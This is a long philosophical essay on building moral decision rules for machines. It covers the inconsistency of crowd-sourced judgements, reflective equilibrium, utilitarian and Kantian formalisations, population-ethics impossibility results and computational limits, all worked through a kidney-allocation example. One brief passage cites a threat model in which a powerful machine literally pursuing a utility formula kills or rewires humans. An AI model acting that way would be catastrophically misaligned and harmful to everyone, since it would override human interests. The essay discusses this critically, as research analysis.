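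### How consistent people can produce an inconsistent standard

A machine that learns from several people can be inconsistent even if each of them is consistent. Suppose three judges hear a report that patient A drank alcohol against medical advice. They agree that the report weakens A's claim to the kidney only if it is true and such drinking weakens a claim, and they know of nothing else that would weaken A's claim.

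| | A drank against advice | Such drinking weakens a claim | A's claim is weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent with one another. But most judges hold that A drank, most hold that such drinking weakens a claim, and most deny that A's claim is weakened. Anyone who accepted all three majority verdicts would contradict themselves.

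The panel can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and drawing the conclusion from the results. A's claim is then weakened, although two of the three judges think it is not. The panel can instead vote only on the conclusion. A's claim then stands, but the panel cannot explain why, because its majority views on the reasons support the opposite conclusion.

A program like Delphi, which answers one question at a time, is vulnerable to this problem. If it learned the most common answer to each question, it would give all three majority verdicts. The voting system for cars avoids the contradiction because it compares whole outcomes without putting reasons to a vote. This also means it could show an injured pedestrian how the public weighted each feature, but not why.

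The second premise is therefore unreliable, because learning can remove inconsistencies in people's judgements and can also introduce new ones. This weakens the argument as stated, but critics can still object to the inconsistencies that learning introduces, which more careful human judges would not prevent.

### What an inconsistent standard can still do

The third premise is that an inconsistent standard is useless. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned strictly from contradictory rules could derive any decision. But people with contradictory views on abortion do not go on to accept arbitrary conclusions about other matters, such as that kidneys should go to the tallest patient. Likewise, a system that learns from people's verdicts can be unreliable about one kind of case without becoming unreliable about others.

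The program can also treat instability as a warning. It can follow the public's answers where they hold steady, and draw lots or refer the case to a committee if the answers about two patients change with the wording of the question. The program would then have guidance in most cases, but not in many of the cases where the hospital wanted help.

Justification is more demanding. If A loses the kidney because the questionnaire happened to mention B's children first, A has a legitimate complaint, even if the questionnaire works well for other patients. The complaint is weaker if A and B have nearly equal claims to the kidney, because a fair lottery could also have gone against A. It is strongest if the wording hid a clear difference between their claims. The third premise is therefore right about verdicts that framing or chance decides, but it does not discredit other verdicts.

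### Repairs and their costs

The simplest way to make human judgements more consistent before a machine learns from them is to average over many people. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Conitzer and others, which suggests that individuals' moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate". Suppose there is a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if misleading wording lowers everyone's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Because averaging amplifies shared error even as it reduces random error, the size of the Moral Machine's sample does not protect against a flaw in its format.

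Talat and colleagues add that averaging suits questions like the weight of an ox, which crowds have estimated well, because someone can check the answer by weighing the ox. Nobody can check a moral answer this way, so even if moral questions have right answers, a designer cannot tell from the result whether the crowd was wise or misled.

Another repair is to discard biased answers. This is easy to defend when the bias comes from the order of the questions, since nobody thinks that order matters morally. Calling a preference for parents a bias is harder to defend, because it takes a side on a moral question the survey was supposed to answer. Discarding participants with unstable answers also has a drawback. In the larger kidney study, it would have excluded more than a third of participants and left a standard drawn from those who find such choices easier.

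Designers could instead ask for reflective judgements, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Philosophers who had to pause and consider other descriptions of a case were as susceptible to framing as before. However, *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) cites research in which drawing people's attention to the importance of framing reduced its effect. It also cites findings that people judge other people's arguments more accurately than their own, which suggests that discussion might work better than thinking alone. But discussion would cost far more than a website, and fewer people could take part.

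#### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophy's most influential method for resolving inconsistency in moral judgements is reflective equilibrium, in which people revise both their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. John Rawls described it in 1971. In 1951, he had proposed a procedure in which philosophers would collect people's judgements about many cases and look for the principles behind them, without using those principles to correct the judgements. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this earlier procedure.

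In the kidney case, a hospital might start with the principle that the kidney should go to the patient expected to gain more years of life, which favours A. The staff might also feel sure that B, who has two children and has waited six years, should get it. They could revise the principle so that waiting counts, or keep the principle and give up their judgement about B. Either change would restore consistency, so the method may not settle who gets the kidney. Two hospitals that start from different convictions may end up with different rules.

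Jiang and colleagues built a rough mechanical version of the method. Their program paraphrases a description, splits it into parts, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then identifies which verdicts conflict and searches for the overall judgement that best satisfies the logical constraints. For genocide "for greater good", it replaced Delphi's neutral verdict with a negative one. The program did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on questions that users had designed to trip it up, and 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones. The improvement was modest and relied on principles that no survey had supplied.

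Cecchini and colleagues describe a political version by Savulescu and others, in which policymakers screen public attitudes for prejudice and look for an overlap with the major ethical theories. If the theories disagree about A and B, there may be no overlap.

#### An approach based on intuitions

Cecchini and colleagues make a proposal of their own. They would use only moral intuitions, which they define more narrowly than usual as automatic judgements that people hold with confidence. Confident judgements tend to be more stable, and people making a moral judgement may be less inclined to favour themselves than when they state a preference. Researchers would proceed in three steps:

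1. They collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias, for example by presenting alternative outcomes or reminding participants that an issue is controversial.
2. They look for reasons that justify the intuitions, using ethical theory and psychology.
3. They hand any remaining conflicts to the political process.

A conflict reaches the third step only if both intuitions are free of demonstrable bias, have strong reasons behind them and support different ideas of how an AI system could serve cooperation. One example is driverless transport, where some people want public vehicles that anyone can use and others want private cars for the freedom they bring.

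Cecchini and colleagues anticipate the objection "garbage in, garbage out", since people can be confident in racist intuitions. They answer that good experiments can reduce prejudice, and admit that this requires some moral assumptions at the start, such as respect for human dignity. Such assumptions seem unavoidable, and admitting them is more honest than claiming neutrality. The more serious problem is that people are least confident about close cases, so a method that keeps only confident intuitions will often give no answer about patients like A and B. The politicians would then have to decide how much a year of waiting is worth, which is what the hospital hoped to learn from the public.

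### Copying today's judgements

A separate objection, which does not depend on inconsistency, is that machines trained on present opinion could hold back moral progress. A society that accepted slavery without inner conflict would provide a very consistent standard. Smoothing out disagreement to improve consistency could make the problem worse by removing the views of dissenters who turn out to be right.

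In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) explain how this might happen. People prefer machines that share their values, so manufacturers build machines that reflect prevailing ones. Users come to rely on the machines and question them less. Moral reform has usually come from minorities who persuaded a majority through argument, example and sacrifice, but such minorities lose influence over every decision that people hand to a machine. Kenward and Sinclair compare the result with outdated rules in English employment law, which survived from the days of masters and servants partly because later law built on them.

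They use a minimal test to avoid relying on a complete theory of progress. Under this test, morality has progressed if a change in values makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without a matching increase in human rights violations. Their main example is the environment, where they think prevailing values are inadequate.

Surveying people again every few years would help, but if the machine has influenced its users in the meantime, the new survey will partly measure the old standard. Talat and colleagues also object that a moral standard derived from existing opinions appeals to the majority while giving nobody a chance to argue back, which they call "populism without democracy". The strength of this objection depends on the machine's design. Patients can campaign to change a points formula that a hospital publishes for allocating kidneys, but they would find it much harder to campaign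 against the millions of numerical settings inside a language model.

Kenward and Sinclair doubt that designers could solve the problem by building in better values than the public's. Many sets of values would count as progress on their test, and an engineer who picked one would lack even the limited democratic legitimacy of following public opinion. Users might also reject the machine, since people tend to resent those who seem to claim moral superiority, but Kenward and Sinclair know of no research that has tested this reaction with machines. The point about legitimacy is stronger, and it applies to the theory-led approach too. A designer who installs an ethical theory has also chosen values on other people's behalf, and if the theory is wrong, the machine will preserve that mistake too.

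### Ethical theories also rely on intuitions

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would help the theory-led approach only if ethical theories did not depend on the same unreliable judgements, and they seem to depend on them. Philosophers commonly test a theory by looking for cases in which it gives an unacceptable answer. If a theory implies that a judge should convict an innocent person to prevent a riot, many people count this against the theory because of a moral intuition about the case. Defenders of a theory often appeal to intuitions too, though usually to more general ones, such as that everyone's well-being matters equally.

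The same is true of philosophers who attack intuitions. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) discusses Peter Singer's argument about a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think it seriously wrong to let the child die to keep one's clothes clean, but not to buy luxuries with money that could have saved a starving child abroad. Singer thinks that distance improperly influences these reactions, but the claim that distance is morally irrelevant is also an intuition. Someone who rejected all intuitions would have no reason to prefer Singer's conclusion to its opposite.

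Sharon Street argues that if our first moral judgements were badly distorted, later reflection has only tested distorted judgements against other distorted judgements. This problem would affect a utilitarian program as much as one trained on a survey. A theory-led designer can reply that a theory needs only a few general intuitions, whereas a survey takes in millions of verdicts on cases, including some influenced by the order and wording of the questions. That reply works only if there is reason to trust the general intuitions more than the verdicts.

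### Trusting some intuitions over others

Huemer, a moral realist, offers such reasons. He believes that we know moral facts through intuition, but he does not think that all intuitions deserve equal trust.

His first answer to Street is that unreliable evidence can support a reliable conclusion. Imagine that six witnesses to a robbery, who have not talked to one another, report the getaway car's number plate. Two give the same number, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the shared number is almost certainly right, because two people would rarely make the same mistake by chance. Similarly, true intuitions should fit together, while intuitions distorted by various errors should not.

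The analogy is less helpful for a choice between two patients. A match between number plates is strong evidence because there are billions of possible plates, but when the only options are A and B, at least three of any six people must agree. The witnesses must also be independent, and people who read the same misleading questionnaire are not independent. Agreement across a large and varied set of judgements would be better evidence, provided that a shared bias did not produce it.

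Huemer's second answer is that people can find reasons to distrust an intuition without relying on other moral intuitions. Evidence that an intuition comes from evolution or self-interest makes it less credible, although it does not show that the opposite is true. He recommends four rules, in paraphrase:

1. Look for many intuitions that fit together, and do not rest much on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that are not widely shared, or that flatter one's own culture.
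3. Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour likely to promote reproduction, especially if they fit badly with others.
4. Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

He therefore criticises the common form of reflective equilibrium, which changes as little as possible and weighs intuitions mainly by how strongly people feel them, even though a strong feeling may only be a strong bias.

In the kidney case, a designer who followed Huemer's third rule would give less weight to the public's feeling that B's two children count in B's favour, because evolution would probably have favoured concern for children and those who care for them. The same suspicion applies to the preference for the young in the Moral Machine results. But it justifies only caution, since losing a parent harms a child whatever the origin of our concern, and an impartial observer could count that harm too.

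Huemer also compares intuitions by how general they are. He thinks judgements about particular cases are the most exposed to emotion, culture and evolution. Very general principles are less exposed, but people tend to accept them after thinking only of typical cases. Principles in between, such as "adultery is wrong", can suffer from both problems. Cecchini and colleagues disagree that general intuitions are less prone to bias, and would not give any level priority. But Huemer's preference is narrower than their objection suggests. He especially trusts intuitions he calls formal, which limit how judgements may fit together without calling anything good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive, which rules out circular rankings. Another is that two cases with the same facts must have the same moral status.

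He shows how such principles could overturn a common moral belief. Many people think it wrong to harm one person in certain ways even if someone else gains slightly more. Suppose there are two acts of this kind:

| | Effect on person 1 | Effect on person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

On the common view, each act is wrong, but doing both makes everyone better off, so doing both seems permissible. Huemer considers the principle that if two acts are each wrong, then doing both is wrong. Surgery is a counterexample, because it is wrong to anaesthetise a patient and not operate, and wrong to operate without an anaesthetic, but surgeons rightly do both. On his more careful version, doing both is wrong if one act is wrong and the second is wrong given that one does the first. This permits surgery, because operating on an anaesthetised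 patient is not wrong. It still creates a problem for the common view if the second act in the table remains a forbidden harm after the first.

Defenders of the common view can deny that it does, since person 2 is better off overall once both acts are done. Huemer acknowledges this reply and does not claim to have refuted the view. His example shows how a formal principle can expose conflicting beliefs, but people still need other reasons to decide which belief to give up.

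This limits how much his answer helps either approach. Formal intuitions would lead a designer to reject the hospital rule that ranked three patients in a circle, and to correct Delphi's unequal treatment of rich and poor. But they do not determine whether one more year of life for A outweighs five more years of waiting for B, and Huemer says they are not enough to produce a substantive ethical system. A theory-led designer who wants an answer must therefore add a substantive principle and defend it against the same doubts about intuition that the argument from inconsistency raised against the public's judgements.

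## Utilitarian ethics as a decision rule

Utilitarianism gives a theory-led designer a substantive principle in the form of one short formula. For each act *a* open to it, a utilitarian machine calculates

V(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

and performs the act with the highest V. Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the machine performs *a*, and uᵢ(o) is the well-being of person *i* in that outcome. In words, the machine multiplies each person's well-being in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results for everyone. This takes five steps:

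1. List the available acts.
2. List everyone whom any of the acts could affect.
3. Predict the possible outcomes of each act and their probabilities.
4. Put a number on each person's well-being in each outcome, using one scale for everyone.
5. Multiply, add, and choose the act with the highest total. If several acts tie, any of them is right.

Applying the utilitarian formula requires predicting outcomes, which is a scientific task, and computing a sum, which is arithmetic. It also requires moral decisions about who counts and what well-being consists of, which the formula doesn't settle.

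A machine that follows the formula easily meets the demands of consistency. Like any system that scores its options, it cannot rank patient A above B, B above C, and C above A. It gives the same answer whenever the same numbers are entered, and rewording a case can change the verdict only if it leads someone to enter different numbers.

### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, one of the first ethical programs, which shares its name with the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the net pleasure it is likely to produce. The user named each person an act would affect and chose from two menus how pleasurable the effect would be and how likely it was. Jeremy scored pleasure in whole numbers from 2 ("very pleasurable") to −2 ("very displeasurable"), and likelihood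 as 0.8 ("very likely"), 0.5 ("somewhat likely") or 0.2 ("not very likely"). It multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products for each act, and displayed the act or acts with the highest total.

The kidney case shows how much the result depends on the ratings the user enters. A's 60 per cent chance of success is closest to "somewhat likely", and B's 80 per cent is "very likely". If the user rates a successful transplant as "very pleasurable" for either patient, A scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and B scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so B gets the kidney. If she rates A's 15 extra years as "very pleasurable" and B's 10 as only "somewhat pleasurable", B's score falls to 0.8 and A gets it. These scores leave out the disappointment of the patient who misses out, assuming it would be the same either way. The team also described a fuller formula that multiplies in the duration of the pleasure, which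 would remove this problem.

Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete and practical, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They judged that hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet the first three demands but not the last. They also thought that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as people do, because it would do the sums strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible act. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and claims that a machine would calculate utility more reliably than people ever could. A machine does add more reliably, but Jeremy's user supplied every number that mattered, and she could be as biased or changeable as anyone who answers a survey.

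### The kidney case as a sum

If well-being is measured simply in expected years of life, the calculation is short:

| | Kidney to A | Kidney to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected years | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 |
| B's expected years | 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

A wins by one year, with 9 expected years gained against 8 for B. But B has two children, who would also benefit if she lived longer. Suppose each child gains a fraction *w* of every expected year that B gains. B's total is then 8(1 + 2*w*) years, which exceeds A's 9 when *w* is above 0.0625. So B wins if a year with their mother is worth more than about 23 days of extra well-being to each child, and most people would surely put it higher.

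That does not settle the case for B, because anyone who counts the children has to count everyone else too. Suppose w is 0.1, which raises B's side to 9.6 years. If A has a single close friend who gains 0.07 of every year that A gains, A's side rises to 9.63 and the decision goes back to A. But the system has no information about A's friends. A hospital that records dependent children but not friends therefore favours parents, whatever formula it uses.

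Years are also a crude measure of well-being. Suppose that both patients would be on dialysis whenever they lacked a working kidney, and that a year on dialysis contains 70 per cent of the well-being of a year without it. A's lead then grows from 1 year to about 1.4, because a successful transplant would spare A five years of dialysis and B only two.

None of these sums includes B's six years on the waiting list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the basic intuition behind the theory is that what is right is whatever makes the future go best, since nobody can change the past. On this view, B's long wait matters only through its effects, for example if losing out after six years would hurt more than losing out after one.

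### Versions of the theory

Utilitarians disagree about how to fill these gaps. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) calls the open choices "free variables" and discusses many on which people's intuitions conflict.

A utilitarian decision rule must specify whether to count pleasure, as hedonistic utilitarians do, or the satisfaction of desires, as preference utilitarians do. Suppose a woman dies wrongly believing that her sister will raise her children. Her last months are as peaceful as if the belief were true, so a hedonistic utilitarian sees no loss to her, but a preference utilitarian does, because her strongest preference is unfulfilled. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* identifies the fulfilment of preferences as the most plausible goal for a machine. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*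 tentatively favours a version based on idealised preferences, but leaves open which beings have preferences that count and how to compare their strength.

Another choice is between act and rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian program follows whichever allocation rule would produce the most well-being if every hospital adopted it, rather than calculating each allocation separately. Waiting time could then matter again. Waiting would be more frightening if patients knew that a newcomer with slightly better prospects could always overtake them, so a rule that gave some credit for waiting might prevent enough misery to outweigh the years of life lost. Such a rule could give the kidney to B even though the calculation for this one case favours A.

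Rule utilitarianism has a familiar difficulty with exceptions. If the best rule includes every exception that would increase well-being, it recommends the same acts as act utilitarianism. If it leaves some out, the machine must sometimes choose an act with lower expected well-being, even though the rule's only purpose is to increase well-being.

The philosopher William Bauer has argued for a machine that combines established moral rules with a utility calculator, drawing on R. M. Hare's two levels of moral thinking. Bauer thinks this design would capture the most important strengths of a machine modelled on virtue ethics and have further advantages. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) compares the two designs and finds serious problems in both, which it traces to the complex relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning. A more practical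 problem is deciding when the machine should stop relying on a rule and start calculating, since checking whether a rule still serves well-being also takes some calculation.

### When the machine is powerful

Utilitarians who define well-being differently often recommend much the same acts. Most of them, for example, oppose torture and support medical research. Shulman and colleagues argue that machines built on different versions of utilitarianism would not converge in the same way. *Moral Divergence*, an Alignment Forum entry by pedrochaves, summarises their argument that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people state are mostly justifications added afterwards. Human utilitarians therefore agree partly because they share intuitions that their theories do not mention, and a machine that had only the stated theory would lack those intuitions.

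Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine what would happen if a machine with almost unlimited power followed one version to the letter:

| What the machine pursues | What it might do |
|---|---|
| The most pleasure | Fill the world with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience |
| The least human suffering | Kill all humans painlessly |
| The most satisfied human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |

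The machine might rewire people because their present desires conflict, both within one person and between people, so changing the desires would be easier than satisfying them. Among theories of this kind, Muehlhauser and Helm recommend those based on ideal preferences as a promising approach.

A utilitarian decision rule would give nearly all resources to a "utility monster", a being that benefits from them far more than anyone else. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could come to gain far more than humans from the same resources. It adds that most reasonable moral views would have some trouble with such beings, so this is not an objection to utilitarianism alone.

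These predictions assume a machine that pursues a written formula literally and can reshape the world to satisfy it. A kidney program that can only choose between A and B cannot rewire people. The language models of the 2020s also absorb many intuitions from human writing that a formula lacks. But the examples show that a definition can give sensible answers to ordinary choices and terrible ones when the machine has more options. A designer who has tested a definition only on ordinary cases cannot tell whether it will give sensible answers in others.

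### Choices about who will exist

Utilitarians also disagree about whether to maximise total or average well-being. The two views rank the options in the same order when the machine's choice does not affect who exists. Suppose, however, that giving A the kidney creates a 10 per cent chance that A will have a child, who would live for 80 years. On the total view, this adds 0.1 × 80 = 8 expected years to the case for giving A the kidney, which equals B's entire expected gain. On the average view, a child who is about as happy as other people adds nothing.

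The total and average views both rank some outcomes in ways that are hard to accept. The total view ranks 200 million people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1, above a million people with a well-being of 100, because the larger population has twice the total. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view can rank adding a person in agony above adding several happy people. If 100 people have a well-being of 100, adding one person at −50 lowers the average to 98.5, while adding ten happy people at 80 lowers it to 98.2.

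It is natural to hope for a better formula, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations must violate some attractive demand. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a simple version of the result with four demands, which in paraphrase are:

- **Quality.** There is some population of equally and very happy people that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
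- **Addition.** Making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Equality.** If a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Dominance.** If everyone is equally well off, raising everyone to the same higher level is an improvement.

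Let P be a population that fits the first demand, and consider three others:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | A million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in R, all at 3 |

By Addition, Q is at least as good as P. By Equality, R is at least as good as Q if Q is large enough. By Dominance, S is better than R. So S is better than P. But the lives in S are barely worth living, so Quality implies that P is at least as good as S.

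Utilitarianism can still be consistent, because the total view gives up Quality, the average view gives up Addition, and each then ranks all four populations without contradiction. Some philosophers accept the consequences of such a choice. Huemer, for example, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus. He also thinks that learning from human feedback would not avoid the problem, because people who compare populations two at a time will express the same conflicting demands. Assigning relative weights to total and average well-being fails too, because weights that seem right for today's population could let the total overwhelm the average in a much larger one.

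He would instead make the machine's goals uncertain, in one of two ways. The first lets the machine treat some options as incomparable. At least two of the steps from P to Q, R, S and back to P must then be left open, because any three firm steps settle the fourth by transitivity. The second gives the machine probabilities that one population is better than another. Any single ranking violates at least one of the four demands, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one demand must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. In general, for a cycle of *n* steps, at least one of these risks must be 1/n or more.

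Eckersley suggests that an uncertain machine could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask a human. He admits that none of the ways of handling uncertain choices is ideal. Asking a human also means relying on the judgements that the theory was supposed to replace. For a hospital choosing between two living patients, a simpler solution is to leave possible future children out of the sum. This avoids the theorem in practice, but it is still a moral position that needs defending.

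### What a machine can compute

Even after a designer has made all these choices, the machine may be unable to finish the calculation. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies how quickly the amount of computation grows as moral problems get larger. He first assumes that the machine can look up the value of any outcome instantly. Finding the best of *n* acts then takes about *n* steps, so choosing between A and B is trivial.

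Plans that combine several acts are much harder to evaluate. Two acts may achieve more together than separately, or less, so the machine has to check every combination. For n acts there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four acts and more than a billion for thirty. At a billion combinations per second, checking them all would take 13 days for fifty acts and almost 37 years for sixty. If the order of the acts matters too, even four acts make 64 plans.

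Real machines also have to predict outcomes. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each link. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard, which means computer scientists do not expect to find any method that stays fast for every large network. Approximating them is also NP-hard in general. Planning with incomplete information and no end date is even harder, because no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

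These limits also apply to other theories. A rule such as "act as you would want everyone to act" requires predictions of how others will respond, and Stenseke finds that this often leads to equally intractable calculations. Reasoning about rules in formal logic can also be undecidable, meaning that no program could answer every question. A machine that learns morality from examples has a different problem, because no learning method works well on every possible set of examples. Stenseke illustrates this with three days of weather, each sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences, and any prediction method gets all three days right in one of them and all three wrong in another.

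Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is correct if a perfect machine has to find the exact best answer to every problem, but people cannot do that either. The results describe worst cases, and he notes that small problems and simple networks can remain manageable. The risk is that designers will oversimplify their model of a situation to make the calculation manageable. For example, a network that leaves out B's children will be quicker to calculate but may give the wrong answer.

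A utilitarian can also reply that the formula is a standard for what makes an act right, not a method for making decisions. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all understood their principle this way. A doctor can accept the principle and still follow rules of thumb. But a machine needs a procedure, and a shortcut that has worked so far may miss a better option that further calculation would have found. The designer cannot use the formula to decide how much well-being to risk for speed without starting another calculation.

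### The surgeon who kills one to save five

The standard objection to utilitarianism is independent of these difficulties. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and could save them by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. If each of the six would otherwise have 30 years to live, killing the visitor saves 150 years of life and loses 30. Most people still think the killing would be monstrous. Anderson and colleagues used a similar example of killing one person to save five to explain why most ethicists reject the theory behind Jeremy.

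Some utilitarians answer that this calculation leaves out important consequences. If surgeons did such things, people would avoid hospitals, and far more than five might die. Critics can reply by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. Such secrecy is easier to imagine for one surgeon than for a program, which may run in hundreds of hospitals and leave records in all of them. But the utilitarian answer makes the wrongness of killing the visitor depend on the risk of discovery, which seems to be the wrong reason for sparing him.

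Other utilitarians accept the theory's verdict and say the conflicting intuition is mistaken. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether such conflicts reveal a fault in the theory or in our moral intuitions. The evidence that framing affects judgements about sacrificing one person for others supports these utilitarians less than it seems to, because the order of the cases in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiment had little effect on how people rated killing someone directly. This consistency does not prove the intuition right, but a utilitarian who wants to dismiss it needs an argument other than inconsistency.

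A designer can rule out the surgeon's option by limiting what a machine may do. A kidney program that can only name a recipient for a donated organ will never propose killing a donor. If the designer sets this limit because it will produce the most well-being in the long run, the machine is still utilitarian at the level of rules. But if she sets it because killing the visitor would wrong him, she has added part of another theory.

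### Verdicts that survive the open choices

A designer can measure how much a verdict depends on the choices the formula leaves open by finding the point at which the verdict changes. In the original case, B overtakes A once w passes 0.0625, which is so low that the one-year lead means very little. If A's chance of success were also 80 per cent, A would gain 12 expected years, and w would have to exceed 0.25 for B to overtake A. If A also had two children, A would win whatever the value of w, because the children would add the same proportion to both totals. Utilitarians who disagree about how much children matter could then still agree about who should receive the kidney.

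The theory is most useful for verdicts like this last one. It also settles cases in which one option is better for everybody, though few people need a theory for those. It does not settle cases in which reasonable values of w fall on both sides of the threshold, or cases in which the choice affects who will exist. Many cases of the first kind are close calls, and people waver over them too. A utilitarian program with a fixed w will still pick an option, however narrow the margin, and the patients may never learn that the result depended on a number its designer chose. It would be more honest to have the program show the threshold beside the verdict, and refer the case to a committee when the threshold lies within the range that people reasonably dispute.

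## Kantian ethics as a decision rule

Kantian ethics attracts designers who worry about inconsistent moral judgements because its best-known test is a test of consistency. Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on a maxim that they can will as a law for everyone. A machine that applied the formula would search for a contradiction, a task that suits computers, and would not need a list of wrong acts or a number for each person's well-being.

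### From a maxim to a verdict

The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes how recent Kantians turned the formula into a procedure that begins with identifying the maxim. In outline, it has three steps:

1. State the maxim, which says what the agent will do, in which circumstances and for what end.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on that maxim.
3. Check whether the agent could still act on it in that world without contradiction. If not, the act is wrong.

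Kant's standard example is a lying promise. A woman needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that she does not intend to keep. Her maxim is "when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money". If everyone who needed money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and hers would get her nothing. She cannot consistently will both that her promise works and that everyone does what she is doing. Whether or not she would enjoy a world without loans, the plan is wrong because it works only if other people are more honest than she is.

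Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On the logical reading, the act must become impossible once everyone does it, as lying promises would because nobody would make or accept promises any more. That reading struggles with violence, since people could go on killing one another even if everyone did it. On Christine Korsgaard's practical reading, there is a contradiction if the act would no longer achieve its end. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, applies this reading to a job applicant who plans to murder her rival to get and keep the job. If every applicant did the same, somebody would murder her too, and she would not keep the job. The practical reading handles this case well, but a killer who acts from hatred and does not mind dying could still achieve his end in a world of such killers.

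Some maxims fail even though everyone could follow them. Kant accepted that a world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, but thought no one could rationally will it, because everyone needs help at some point. In Olson's version, people cannot stay alive without some help, and a person has to be alive to will anything. The resulting duty is looser than the duty not to make lying promises, because it requires people to help sometimes but leaves open whom they help and how much.

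### Putting the test into logic

Thomas Powers was one of the first to ask whether a machine could run the test. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he thought a simple consistency check could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory, but worried that it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. The maxim of the lying promise, for example, does not contradict itself as a sentence, and the conflict appears only when the program also has information about how lenders react to widespread lying.

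Powers considered adding "buttressing" rules to give the test extra premises. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, notes that Kant himself used such premises. For example, his argument against suicide from self-love assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Powers pointed out that buttressing rules have exceptions, so a machine would sometimes have to withdraw a conclusion after learning a new fact, which ordinary deduction never requires. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), he compared three ways the test might work. A machine could use straightforward deduction from facts, use commonsense reasoning that tolerates exceptions, or revise a set of commitments much as people revise their beliefs.

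In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) tried to derive ethical principles from what makes reasons coherent. They wanted to avoid relying on moral intuitions, which are influenced by irrelevant details and give no guidance where experts disagree. They start from the idea that an action, unlike a mere movement, rests on the agent's reasons. If she considers those reasons sufficient, she must accept that they would justify the same action by anyone else to whom they applied. She must therefore be able to believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them.

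Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, express this generalisation principle in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. An agent *a* may do A for reasons C only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The parts of the formula mean the following:

- C(a) says that the reasons apply to *a*, and A(a) says that *a* does the act.
- ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) says that everyone treats C as justifying A.
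- P says that the whole combination is physically possible.
- ◇ₐ says that *a* can rationally believe this.

In words, *a* must be able to believe that everyone could adopt her plan while her own reasons still applied and she still acted on them. One of the borrower's reasons is that a false promise will get her the money. She cannot rationally believe that this would still be true if everyone in her position lied, so her plan fails the test.

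Kim and colleagues use the formula to separate moral principles from facts. For each plan, the principle generates a "test proposition", which a system that learns from data can test. Suppose someone wants to steal a watch because she would like one and can get away with it. Researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond if such thefts became common. The owners would presumably install better security, so the thief could no longer get away with it. Their answers are evidence about what shops would do, and researchers don't have to treat the owners' moral opinions as a standard. This is an advantage over training a machine on moral verdicts, although people's predictions can be unreliable too.

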